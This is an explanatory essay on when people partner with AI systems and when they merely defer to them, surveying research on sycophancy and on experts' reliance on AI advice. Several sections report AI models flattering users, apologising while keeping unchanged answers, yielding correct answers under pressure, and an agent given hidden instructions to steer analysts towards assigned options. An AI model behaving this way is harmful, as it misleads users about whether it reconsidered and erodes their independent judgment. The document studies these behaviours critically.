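No single author proposes all of these criteria. The criterion about the person's view comes from the definition of deference, and Bratman's idea of mutual responsiveness extends it to the AI. The criterion about reopening comes from Klein and colleagues' requirement that each party be able to redirect the others, and the one about answering for the result comes from the dispute over calling software a "teammate". The ability to notice errors matters because overriding an adviser helps only people who can tell when the adviser is wrong.

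Other writers define partnership differently. *Generative AI User Experience* (2026) describes an "epistemic partnership" in education, in which learners, teachers and AI build knowledge together, and distinguishes it from mere interactivity. *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems* (2026) sets four conditions for calling an AI a "cognitive partner". One is that the human treats the AI's contributions as inputs to further thinking, without reconstructing them in full. A doctor who copies the diagnosis of endocarditis and then thinks hard about which antibiotic to use would meet that condition, although she has deferred on the diagnosis. But the paper sensibly treats the difference between a tool and a partner as a matter of degree. The five criteria are also matters of degree, and a person may meet them on one question but not on the next.

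### Whether the person responds to reasons

One could test this criterion by changing the reasons while keeping the answer fixed. Suppose every doctor sees an AI's list of diagnoses with endocarditis ranked first, but half see the fever and murmur given as the reasons and the rest see the patient's blood group. Doctors who respond to reasons will be less confident in the diagnosis if they see the blood group, while doctors who defer will be equally confident either way.

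A doctor meets the criterion if they read about the murmur, remember that anaemia alone can cause one, and become less sure of endocarditis. A doctor who concludes that the murmur is decisive also meets it.

It is harder to classify a doctor who finds the AI's reasons weak but moves towards its answer anyway because the system has been right nine times in ten. That record is also evidence, and on the total evidence view she should give it weight. She still responds to reasons if a better explanation would have moved her further. If she would have ended up 90 per cent confident whatever the explanation was, she is deferring, even if she read it in full.

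Giving people reasons can also make them more deferential. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning some models display, fosters deference by making a system seem more human and cognitively superior. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier research in which teams that saw an AI's explanations sometimes deferred blindly. People may therefore feel persuaded by an explanation only because it is fluent.

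This objection applies to counting explanations or asking people whether they read them, but not to testing whether people can tell good explanations from bad ones. It also suggests withholding the model's answer. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Jain and colleagues found that raters relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence without the model's answer, and so could not copy it.

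### Whether the AI responds to reasons

An AI can also defer to its user. If it changes its diagnosis to leukaemia because a doctor insists on it, it is being sycophantic. In the example of the 1,000 patients, the adviser's agreement raised the doctor's confidence from 90 to 95 per cent because its errors were independent of hers. A sycophantic adviser would have agreed with whatever she said, so its agreement should not raise her confidence at all.

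*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures two ways in which a model can change its answer. Unsupported yielding is the share of correct answers that the model gives up when a user pushes back without new information. Rational updating is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when it receives relevant evidence. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, 2026) draws a similar distinction between "pressure independence" and "evidence responsiveness". A good partner needs to resist pressure and respond to evidence. For example, it should keep endocarditis at the top of the list even if the doctor asks "are you sure?" three times, but move leukaemia up if she mentions the bruising.

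The four small open models that Ma and colleagues tested fell far short of this. On average, they gave up 17 to 74 per cent of their correct answers under pressure, and corrected 54 to 64 per cent of their wrong ones when given a reference note. All four made fewer corrections when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion.

### How models respond to disagreement

A model can also sound as if it has yielded when it has not. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, examined what 14 models do after a user objects to an answer. They prepared 210 questions in seven domains, including health, law and religion, split equally among requests for facts, explanations and advice.

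Once a model had answered, a scripted user challenged it. There were six types of challenge, though not every type suited every question:

| Type of challenge | What the user disputes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | Whether the claim is true | "That's completely false." |
| Evidence or source | The grounds for the claim | "That's baseless." |
| Competence | The model's knowledge or ability | "Your reasoning is flawed." |
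| Established knowledge | Whether experts would agree | "That contradicts standard interpretations." |
| Role | The model's right to give advice | "You're not qualified to advise on this." |
| Accountability | Whether the advice is responsible | "That advice could cause real harm." |

Each challenge had mild, medium and strong versions, and the models produced 32,340 replies in all. Another language model labelled every reply on four points: what happened to the original claim, whose authority the reply rested on, how it handled the disagreement socially, and what support it gave.

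The models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of replies, softened it in 18 per cent, dropped it in 15 per cent and replaced it in under 2 per cent. Yet 85 per cent of replies validated the user, for instance by praising or apologising to them, and only 2 per cent pushed back openly. About a third of replies contained an explicit apology. The models kept their claim in 59 per cent of these and 68 per cent of the rest, so an apology is weak evidence that the answer has changed. A user who reads "you're absolutely right, I apologise" may think the model has reconsidered and then trust an unchanged answer.

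When challenged about advice, models often passed authority to someone else, such as a doctor or lawyer. They did this in 28 per cent of replies about advice and 57 per cent of replies about health advice, compared with 6 per cent of replies about facts. Models differed greatly in how often they abandoned a claim. GPT-5.2 did so in 0.8 per cent of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40 per cent, but the more capable models were not consistently less likely to do so.

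These results are better evidence of how models respond to pressure than of how they respond to reasons, because the scripted users objected without offering anything new. Alnasser and colleagues estimate that about 96 per cent of the first answers to factual questions were correct, so the models were usually right to keep them. The advice had no such check, so we cannot tell whether a model was right to keep its recommendation. The labels for what happened to the claim are also rough. The labelling model agreed with a human expert on 71 per cent of them, though two human experts agreed with each other no more often.

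### When models yield, and why

Models yield much more often when they cannot check what the user claims. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), scripted users pushed an answer on eight models for three turns, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. When the question had a correct answer, the users pushed a wrong one. The models ended up endorsing the wrong answer in 1.3 per cent of conversations about settled facts. On logic puzzles, the rate was 6.4 per cent when a single clue could refute the user's answer, and 48 per cent when it took 12 or 16 clues. On personal choices, which have no correct answer to check, the models ended up endorsing the user's answer in 77 per cent of conversations.

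Emotional appeals and fallacious arguments worked no better than plain repetition. Of the final concessions, 84 per cent had already appeared after the user's first push. Yang and colleagues therefore advise people to ask their question without stating the answer they favour.

They also distinguish cases where a model abandons an answer it could have worked out from cases where it could not solve the problem. Models adopted the user's wrong answer in 3.5 per cent of conversations about difficult puzzles they could reliably solve, compared with 35.5 per cent for those they could not solve. When the team ran two of the models at maximum reasoning, neither adopted a wrong answer on any puzzle or equation, but one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, still endorsed about 90 per cent of personal choices.

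An uncertain model that follows a confident user is a hard case for the criterion. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) points out that some researchers have treated any change from a model's first answer as sycophancy, when part of the change may reflect uncertainty. A human colleague who doesn't know the answer might also go along with someone who sounds sure, but a good colleague would admit that they couldn't check the answer. Whatever caused the change, a model that adopts the user's answer without saying so leaves the user thinking that two parties have reached the same conclusion.

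Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, doubt that models yield mainly to win approval. They told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions, and claims from apparently credible outside sources shifted them more than the user's claims did. They conclude that sycophancy is ordinary updating on new information that gives too much weight to the user's unsupported claims.

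If they are right, a model that resists its users may also resist good evidence. A good partner would treat a user's unsupported opinion very differently from a reliable source. In tests where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 hardly distinguished between the two, adopting 21 per cent of users' suggestions and 27 per cent of those from a source described as trustworthy. Opus 5 therefore looks like a better partner than Claude Sonnet 5 only when the comparison is limited to users' suggestions, 78 per cent of which Sonnet 5 adopted. Sonnet 5 distinguished rather more between users and the trustworthy source, whose suggestions it adopted 98 per cent of the time, but it usually accepted both.

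The same problem appears in training. When Ma and colleagues trained one small model to resist pressure, its unsupported yielding on a set of fact-checking questions fell by 33 points, but its rational updating fell by about 50. A model that ignores evidence is no more of a partner than one that gives in to pressure, so the criterion requires both resistance and updating. Training on both goals together reduced the conflict but did not remove it, and Mohsin reports that rewarding them separately reduced sycophancy in all five models he tried. Combining them therefore seems difficult but not impossible.

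### Whether the person can reopen the matter

A partner has some say over what the work is about. When an AI system is helping a doctor choose an antibiotic, she should still be able to ask whether the patient has an infection at all. She should also be able to decide that comfort matters more than a cure for a dying patient, or propose a test the system has not listed.

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) contrasts arrangements where the final answer must be either the person's or the AI's with those where an exchange can lead to an answer that neither proposed. A screen designed to offer only "accept" and "reject" does not allow a new answer.

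The criterion also requires people to use their freedom to reopen decisions, since anyone with a chatbot has that freedom. But a doctor whose patient is in septic shock has no time to do this, and it would be wrong to count that against her. One case proves little, so it would be more informative to see whether she ever returns to such decisions, for instance when she reviews the night's cases the next day.

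Constantly reopening decisions would ruin most joint work. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) argues that people who plan are under rational pressure not to reconsider their plans without new information. A programmer who redesigned the login module every morning would be a worse partner. The criterion is compatible with this because it calls for reopening a matter when something new turns up, such as another symptom or a budget cut.

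### Whether the person can defend the result and answers for it

Suppose a senior colleague asks the doctor why she took a blood culture before starting antibiotics. She can defend the decision in her own terms if she can explain that the drugs might have kept the bacteria from growing in the laboratory, but not if she can say only that the program recommended it. Answering for the decision means accepting responsibility if it goes wrong and fixing what she can.

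A person can be accountable for a decision without being able to defend it, and the reverse is also possible. An official who signs 200 AI-drafted decisions a day is accountable for all of them but could not defend most of them. A medical student might defend a diagnosis very well even though someone else is accountable for it.

The doctor could also memorize an AI's explanation. The colleague could check for this by asking something the explanation did not cover, such as what the doctor would do if the culture came back negative. Even a good defence does not show that reasons influenced her decision, because she may have thought of it after copying the answer.

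Nobody can defend everything they rely on. Doctors, for example, use laboratory results every day without being able to explain the chemistry. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that a calculator or an AI tool can be a legitimate authority for a task if people understand well enough what it does and what it cannot do. Someone who uses AI to draft a summary must know to check it against the originals. By the same standard, a doctor should be able to explain why the laboratory is a good source on this question and how its result bears on the diagnosis. But if an AI supplied the whole diagnosis, she can defend only her choice of source, so she is deferring to the AI.

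### Whether the person still notices errors

Someone who uses an AI system every day may check it less over time and get worse at checking. Lange calls this loss of skill "expertise atrophy." Detecting it requires looking only at cases where the AI is wrong and counting how often the person notices.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes reviewers who caught most of an AI assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, and the reviewers checked whether each case met a set of requirements. Those with the assistant generally did better than unassisted reviewers or the assistant alone.

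People did much worse in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). A model answered incorrectly on 76 of 122 questions where its confidence was low. One kind of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 points on the questions the model got right, but made no significant improvement on those it got wrong. People who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The tasks differ in too many ways for us to tell what caused the contrast, but knowing where a system tends to fail may help. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research in which teams did better once people understood an AI's strengths and weaknesses, even though the AI was no more accurate than before.

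The criterion is hardest to meet when the AI is nearly always right. If it makes one mistake per 1,000 patients and a doctor sees 20 patients a week, she will encounter about one mistake a year, too few to practise on.

A hospital could instead leave the checking to auditors or a second program, and it should if that protects patients better. But the partner model requires that each side can correct the other, so the doctor would still need to be able to recognise the AI's mistakes.

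### Four cases

The criteria give different results for four kinds of user.

| Criterion | Novice who follows an expert system | Expert who always ends where the AI began | User whose AI always agrees | Pair that splits the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person responds to reasons | No | Unclear | Little | Untested |
| AI responds to reasons | Possibly | Unclear | No | Untested |
| Person reopens the matter | Rarely | Often, without effect | Has no prompt to | Only if something goes wrong |
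| Person defends the result and answers for it | Can defend only the choice of source | Yes | Yes, but has heard one side | For their own half |
| Person notices errors | No | Not so far | No | In their own half |

A trainee in her first week at a pharmacy follows a program that flags dangerous drug combinations. She cannot judge its reasons or spot its mistakes, so she is deferring to it. She is right to defer, because she would otherwise endanger patients. The criteria can be used to classify her relationship with the program, but not to judge whether it is a good one for her. But if she still couldn't question a warning after five years, the pharmacy would have reason to worry.

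A cardiologist might argue with an AI whenever they disagree about a case, and always end up accepting the AI's original answer. Good reasons may have persuaded her, or she may have argued only as a formality before deferring. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) notes more generally that frequent reliance can reflect either sound use of accurate advice or overreliance on bad advice.

Whether always giving in to the AI is evidence of deference depends on how often the AI is right when the two disagree. In the example with independent errors, it was right in 79 per cent of disagreements. If the cardiologist disagreed with such an adviser 34 times, it would probably be wrong in about seven of those cases, and the chance that it was right every time would be about 1 in 2,500. If she gave in every time, that would be strong evidence of deference. But if the AI were right in 99 per cent of their disagreements,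 it would be right in all 34 about 70 per cent of the time, and her giving in every time would be almost no evidence of deference. Testing for deference would then require showing her some wrong answers and seeing how she responded.

The third user has quarrelled with his brother and asks a chatbot whether he was in the right. He gives his reasons, the chatbot's reply endorses them, and he leaves with a better-worded version of his own opinion. He has never heard an objection to it, but he may still seem to do well on several criteria, because he can defend his view at length and could ask for the other side.

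Such agreement can change how people behave. A team led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky at Stanford tested 11 models and ran experiments with 2,405 people. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than other humans did. When given posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. A single conversation with a sycophantic model reduced people's willingness to apologise or resolve a conflict by up to 28 per cent. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reports that making the replies more neutral in tone, with the same content, made no difference. People trusted the affirming models more and preferred them, so users are unlikely to correct the problem by choosing another chatbot.

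In the fourth case, a historian reads a family's French letters while an AI system reads the German ones, and they combine the dates into one timeline without discussing anything. Their silence doesn't settle whether they are partners, because Bratman allows that the intentions behind a shared activity can be tacit. *Cooperation* also argues that philosophers should keep the study of cooperative activities partly separate from that of shared intentions, so the pair might cooperate without having the intentions Bratman describes.

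In the partner model, the human and the AI must be able to correct each other as well as cooperate. Suppose a historian and an AI each read half of a set of letters, and their combined timeline puts the same man in Lyon and Berlin on one day. If the historian asks the AI to recheck its letters and is equally ready to learn that she misread one of her own, they are partners, even if they had never needed to correct each other before. If she accepts the AI's date without checking, she has delegated half the work and is deferring to the AI on the result.

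### Why good results are not a criterion

It would be simpler to call a relationship a partnership whenever the person and the AI do better together. The usual standard is complementarity, which Ferrario and colleagues define by comparing errors. If L stands for the total error on a set of cases, a person and an AI achieve complementarity when

L(together) < min(L(person alone), L(AI alone)).

Complementarity is stricter than Miller's test of whether the user does better with the system than without it. A doctor can pass Miller's test by copying a more accurate program. But copying every answer makes her only as accurate as the program, and complementarity requires the two together to do better than the program alone.

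Doing better together than either does alone does not rule out deference. Suppose a clinic sees 800 adults and 200 children. The AI is right about 95 per cent of the adults but only 60 per cent of the children, so it gets 880 patients right. The doctor is right about 70 per cent of the adults and 85 per cent of the children, so she gets 730 right. The clinic tells her to copy the AI for adults and ignore it for children. Together they get 930 right, more than either gets alone, even though she defers completely on the adults and they never exchange reasons.

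People and AI can also be partners without achieving complementarity. A doctor and an AI may correct each other carefully and still do slightly worse than the AI would have done alone. This seems to be common. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) cites a synthesis of experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of people and AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. If joint results were a criterion for partnership, most of those combinations would have failed it regardless of how the people behaved.

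Ferrario and colleagues raise other problems with using complementarity as a standard on its own. People can calculate it only after they know the right answers, so it can't help a doctor with her current patient. A poor doctor and a poor program can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. It also leaves out who is accountable, how much time the cooperation takes, and whether some groups of patients do worse. Ferrario and colleagues would keep it as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable. Such evidence is useful to a patient deciding whether to accept a diagnosis, even though the patient may not care whether the doctor and the program were partners.

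### When the AI is far more reliable

Partnership becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. Suppose it is right about 99 per cent of 1,000 patients, the doctor is right about 70 per cent, and their errors are independent. They disagree about 304 patients, and the doctor is right about only seven of these. To catch all seven of the AI's errors, she would have to discuss all 304 cases, which would take about 50 hours at ten minutes each. If she corrected those seven but wrongly overruled the AI in eight of the other 297 cases, the AI alone would have been right about more patients.

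*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a formal model. When the human and the AI have largely different information, they can at first do better together than either does alone. As the AI improves, it eventually does better alone than the pair does, because people make mistakes in combining its advice with what they already know. One such mistake is correlation neglect, or treating overlapping information as if it were separate.

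Partnership is not always preferable to deference. People can leave long division to a calculator, and a patient with a treatable infection does not benefit when a doctor insists on contributing to the diagnosis and makes it less accurate.

This argument applies only to questions on which someone has measured the AI's reliability. A system that gets 99 per cent of diagnoses right may have no information about whether a patient would accept a risky operation for a few more months of life. The doctor and patient may still want to work that out with an AI, and they can do so while accepting the system's diagnosis. The argument also does not apply when the doctor has seen something that nobody entered into the system.

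Someone also has to check whether the AI is still as reliable as before. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* applies this to systems that surpass human abilities. If AI assistance leads people to repeat a model's errors, their feedback may reward the model for incorrect or unsafe behaviour. The assistance must therefore make errors easier to detect and preserve people's corrections. In the clinic, doctors might diagnose a random tenth of the patients before seeing the AI's answer, and later compare both diagnoses with the confirmed results. They would still copy the AI's diagnosis for everyone else, but would stay in practice and have some chance of noticing if its accuracy fell.

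## What experiments show about people who work with AI advisers

Researchers can measure how far people follow an AI by changing its advice at random and counting how many people change with it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin did this with 50 professional analysts. According to Anthropic's October 2026 summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, they wanted to test the common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, such as what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

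### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The analysts all had experience with causal inference, which uses data to work out what causes what. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to roll it out or end it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), they worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8.

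Before they could recommend anything, they had to make four choices that had no single correct answer. One was how to measure productivity. If the programme had persuaded farmers to buy more fertiliser, harvests per hectare might have risen a lot while harvests per dollar spent hardly changed. Another was how to compare farms. They could compare enrolled farms with the rest and adjust for known differences, or they could use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group has changed since before the programme began.

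For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, not distort the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. A fifth coin flip did the same for the final recommendation. None of the analysts suspected that the agent's views had been assigned.

The analysts chose their agent's favoured option 86 per cent of the time. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate for each choice.

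| Choice | Options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Equal, or according to its production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Adjusted levels, or difference-in-differences | 82% |
| Farms to assess | All members, or only those enrolled | 81% |

### Follow rates and differences between arms

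A follow rate is the share of cases in which people end up with the adviser's answer. It is easy to misread because people might have chosen that answer anyway. Suppose 80 per cent of analysts prefer yield per hectare and an ordinary agent always recommends it. The follow rate would be at least 80 per cent even if nobody read the recommendation.

The coin flip solves this problem. If analysts ignored the agent, half of them would have an agent that happened to favour their choice, so the follow rate would be about 50 per cent whatever they preferred. Researchers can also compare the two arms of the trial directly. If A and B are the two options, the effect of the agent's lean is

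P(choose A | agent favours A) − P(choose A | agent favours B).

In both arms, analysts chose the option the agent leaned towards 86 per cent of the time and the other option 14 per cent of the time. The difference of 72 percentage points matches the estimate that Herdağdelen and colleagues report. If no analyst opposed the agent out of contrariness, its lean determined 72 per cent of the choices. The analysts would have made the other 28 per cent whichever way the agent leaned, and half of those matched its lean by chance.

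Seventy-two points is a very large effect, and with 200 choices it is not a fluke. But the researchers had told the agent to take a side, and an ordinary agent might argue less insistently. Even without an assigned lean, however, an agent picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs, KIberblick reports. In everyday use, many analysts might therefore receive the same advice, and their follow rate would not measure how much of their agreement came from the agent.

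Some analysts had already taken a side when the agent gave its view. They switched 60 per cent of the time if the agent favoured the other option, compared with 6 per cent if it agreed with them. The 6 per cent is how often people changed their minds without any opposition, so the agent seems to have caused most of the switching. But the agent spoke first on 77 per cent of the decisions, so the switching rates come from a fairly small number of cases.

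### The final recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the recommendation itself. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 54 per cent of analysts recommended a rollout when the agent favoured one, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured the alternative. In the main analysis, which adjusted for some characteristics of the analysts, the effect was 17 percentage points and not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

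TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* adds that this p-value comes from a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the expected direction. A two-sided test would roughly double it. The unadjusted result was significant, with a one-sided p of 0.037, but choosing that result over the main one would defeat the purpose of naming a main analysis in advance. (The researchers registered their plan after the first 17 analysts had started, which is later than ideal.)

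The agent may have influenced recommendations despite this result. If the coin flips put about 25 analysts on each side, the difference between 54 and 36 per cent is compatible with anything from a small negative effect to one of over 40 points. The trial could detect a 72-point effect on 200 choices, but 50 recommendations were too few to measure a modest effect.

The agent may also have influenced the recommendation earlier in the task. The cooperative had set a threshold of a 3 to 4 per cent improvement in productivity, and analysts tended to go by whether their estimate reached it. The estimate depended on choices such as how they measured productivity and compared the farms, so the coin flips had already affected it by the time an analyst asked whether the programme was worth keeping.

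The leans on the four earlier choices predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, with only about three analysts for each of the 16 possible outcomes of the four coin flips, so the prediction might be less accurate for another 50 people. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it means that a person can make the last decision independently after an AI has already settled most of what that decision depends on.

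In a separate test, the agent's lean made analysts 23 points more likely to recommend something that their own estimate did not support, but again the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.110).

### What the analysts said afterwards

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent of those who answered the final questionnaire rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as it had influenced those who gave it the leading role. Analysts who followed the agent on everything were as confident as the rest. So neither a feeling of ownership nor confidence was much use for identifying who had thought independently.

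When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. People who are asked why they chose a method normally give reasons for the method, just as a student who learned a proof from a textbook doesn't mention the textbook every time she uses it. Some press reports nevertheless present the omission as a failure to admit where the arguments came from.

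The omission matters more to the reader of the analysis. A manager would naturally infer from a well-argued justification that the analyst had compared both options. In this trial, many analysts would probably have written an equally good justification for the other option if the coin had landed the other way.

### Persuaded or deferring

Suppose the agent favours difference-in-differences because it removes the effect of lasting differences between farms, such as soil quality. One analyst thinks about the soil, is persuaded and changes her plan. Another defers, accepting the method because the agent usually gets statistics right. The trial counts both as having followed the agent, and both may later write that the method takes care of soil quality.

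The trial cannot show whether analysts were persuaded by the agent or simply deferred to it, because every recommendation came with an argument. Both options were defensible, so the agent could make a good case for whichever one the coin had chosen, and no analyst saw a recommendation backed by a bad argument. The researchers leave the question open, writing that the agent's recommendations settled most of the analysis whether people "were persuaded or went along".

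The other results also leave it unclear whether people deferred. People might repeat an argument because it convinced them, or because they needed something to write. On 39 per cent of the decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. They may have been deferring, or they may have read the argument, thought about it and agreed without typing anything.

An analyst might also have followed the agent out of indifference. If both methods are acceptable and the agent has already written the code for one, she loses little by using it. Most people would call this delegating a small decision, but it becomes a problem when she does it four times and the results together determine whether the programme continues.

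The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, though a good human colleague usually would have. TecnoAndroid reasonably points out that following a convincing and sound argument does not mean giving up one's intellectual independence. An analyst who heard only one side was still responding to reasons, but if she would have found the opposite case equally convincing, her conclusion depended on which side she had heard.

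The analysts were also new to farming, and nearly a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. People with strong views on how to measure a farm's productivity might have resisted more. The trial used one task with synthetic data, so it can't show how much difference that would make.

### Advice that is wrong

When a question has a right answer, researchers can test whether people distinguish good advice from bad. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave report three experiments with 1,372 people, including the one in which people followed 79.8 per cent of a chatbot's wrong answers. The questions were puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, though a quick check shows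 that it costs 5.

Participants could consult a chatbot, and the researchers randomised whether its answer was correct. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were about 25 points more accurate than people without AI when the chatbot was right, and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer. Time pressure affected overall performance, as did combining feedback with payment for correct answers, but neither removed the pattern.

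Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". The name fits better here than it would for the 50 analysts, because anyone can check the answer to a bat-and-ball puzzle by adding two numbers. Even so, changing the AI's answer usually changes its explanation too. Someone persuaded by a fluent but mistaken explanation can look the same as someone who defers.

Chiara Marcoccia, Valerio Capraro and Walter Quattrociocchi tested how people respond to AI advice that is always wrong. According to TecnoAndroid, they gave hard questions to 3,132 people in five experiments and always allowed them to answer "I don't know." People who saw the AI's suggestion chose that answer far less often than people without AI. Their accuracy was about a third as high, but their confidence was nearly twice as high. Paying people for right answers and penalizing them for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

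This finding bears on the oracle model more directly than a follow rate does, because saying "I don't know" keeps a question open. Participants seem to have stopped inquiring once they had a suggestion, when they should have started checking it. The experiments can't show whether people would have treated good advice differently, because they never received any. It isn't foolish to trust a source that is usually right, and participants had no reason to expect one that was always wrong. The rise in confidence is harder to excuse, since people who had been ready to admit they didn't know gained only an unverified suggestion.

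### Reasoning on the screen

Many AI systems now display some of their reasoning, but this may not make people less likely to defer to them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites research in which explanations raised trust even when their content was random and unrelated to the answer. The text that users see may also be a summary by a smaller model, or only a label such as "evaluating".

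The paper's argument about deference is more limited than its title suggests. People defer to a system that seems human only if they also believe it knows more than they do. They wouldn't ask most of their acquaintances to calculate a drug dose, for example. Showing a system's reasoning therefore does not necessarily increase deference by itself.

That seems right, but it is an argument rather than an experimental result, and the paper says its evidence that these misconceptions drive deference is anecdotal. A direct test would keep the answer the same and vary the reasons, as in the example of the patient's blood group. The Anthropic trial had no such comparison, so it can't show how much the agent's arguments added to its recommendations.

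### People who discount an AI that disagrees

Researchers at the University of Michigan have found that people discount an AI that disagrees with them. In 2000, the psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger described a similar pattern with human advisers, "egocentric discounting", in which people give an adviser's opinion less weight than their own. One explanation is that people know their own reasons but can only guess at the adviser's.

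People can discount an AI's disagreement only if they already have a view of their own. On most of the decisions in the Anthropic trial, the agent gave its advice before the analyst had taken a position, and the researchers suspect that many analysts had no opinion yet. The analysts followed the agent 86 per cent of the time, but that figure mostly reflects how people respond when an AI advises them first, so it is compatible with people discounting disagreement.

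People can discount advice and still follow it. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a patient has leukaemia and a 40 per cent chance of endocarditis, and an AI's answer is endocarditis. If she treated the AI as right 80 per cent of the time, her probability for leukaemia would fall to 27 per cent. If she discounted the advice, treating the AI as right only 65 per cent of the time, her probability for leukaemia would fall to 45 per cent, and she would still change her diagnosis to endocarditis. Had she started out 80 per cent sure of leukaemia, the same discounted advice would have left her 68 per cent sure, and she would have kept her diagnosis.

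So a study that measures changes in confidence may find that people discount the AI's advice, where a study that counts final choices finds that they follow it. The two findings also suggest that people may respond poorly to reasons, either by accepting an AI's view too easily when they have none of their own or by ignoring a correction they need when their view is firm.

Asking people for their own view before the AI gives its advice should therefore reduce the AI's influence. KIberblick reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest this as one remedy, along with agents that give the best argument for each option. Asking first may not improve the outcome, though, since people may hold on to a worse answer.

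### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is the best summary of the early experiments on joint performance. It combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). The measure g is the difference between the average results divided by how much results vary within a group, and −0.23 is a small loss.

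The results behind the average differed by task. Adding the AI tended to help where people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make results worse where the AI was better. In one experiment on classifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, while together they reached 90 per cent. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

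A simple calculation shows why it is hard to improve on a better AI. Take the 1,000 patients again, with a doctor who is right about 70 per cent and an AI that is right about 90 per cent. When they disagree, the AI is right about 270 patients and the doctor about 70. Together they beat the AI alone only if

70 × (share of wrong advice rejected) > 270 × (share of right advice rejected).

The doctor must therefore reject wrong advice almost four times as readily as right advice. The people in Shaw and Nave's experiment rejected about 20 per cent of wrong answers and 7 per cent of right ones, which is less than three times as readily. If the doctor did the same in every disagreement, she would correct about 14 of the AI's mistakes and introduce about 20 of her own. The pair would get 894 patients right, and the AI alone would get 900. (Puzzles are not patients, and the published rates also include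 answers that people already agreed with, so this is only an illustration.)

With an AI that is correct on 99 per cent of the patients, the required ratio rises from almost 4 to about 42. People could therefore use quite good judgment and still fall short, so a negative average in the meta-analysis doesn't show that they defer blindly.

The experiments in the meta-analysis predate most of today's chatbots, and often gave people little more than a prediction to accept or reject. Later trials with doctors used language models that could discuss a case. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. Those with the model scored a median of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Access to GPT-4 helped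 very little, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

*From Tool to Teammate* (2025) reports a trial, with 70 clinicians, of an AI system designed for collaboration. The clinician and the AI assessed the case independently. The system then compared the two assessments, listing where they agreed and disagreed and commenting on each. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent, and those who gave their own first scored 82 per cent. Clinicians using conventional resources scored 75 per cent.

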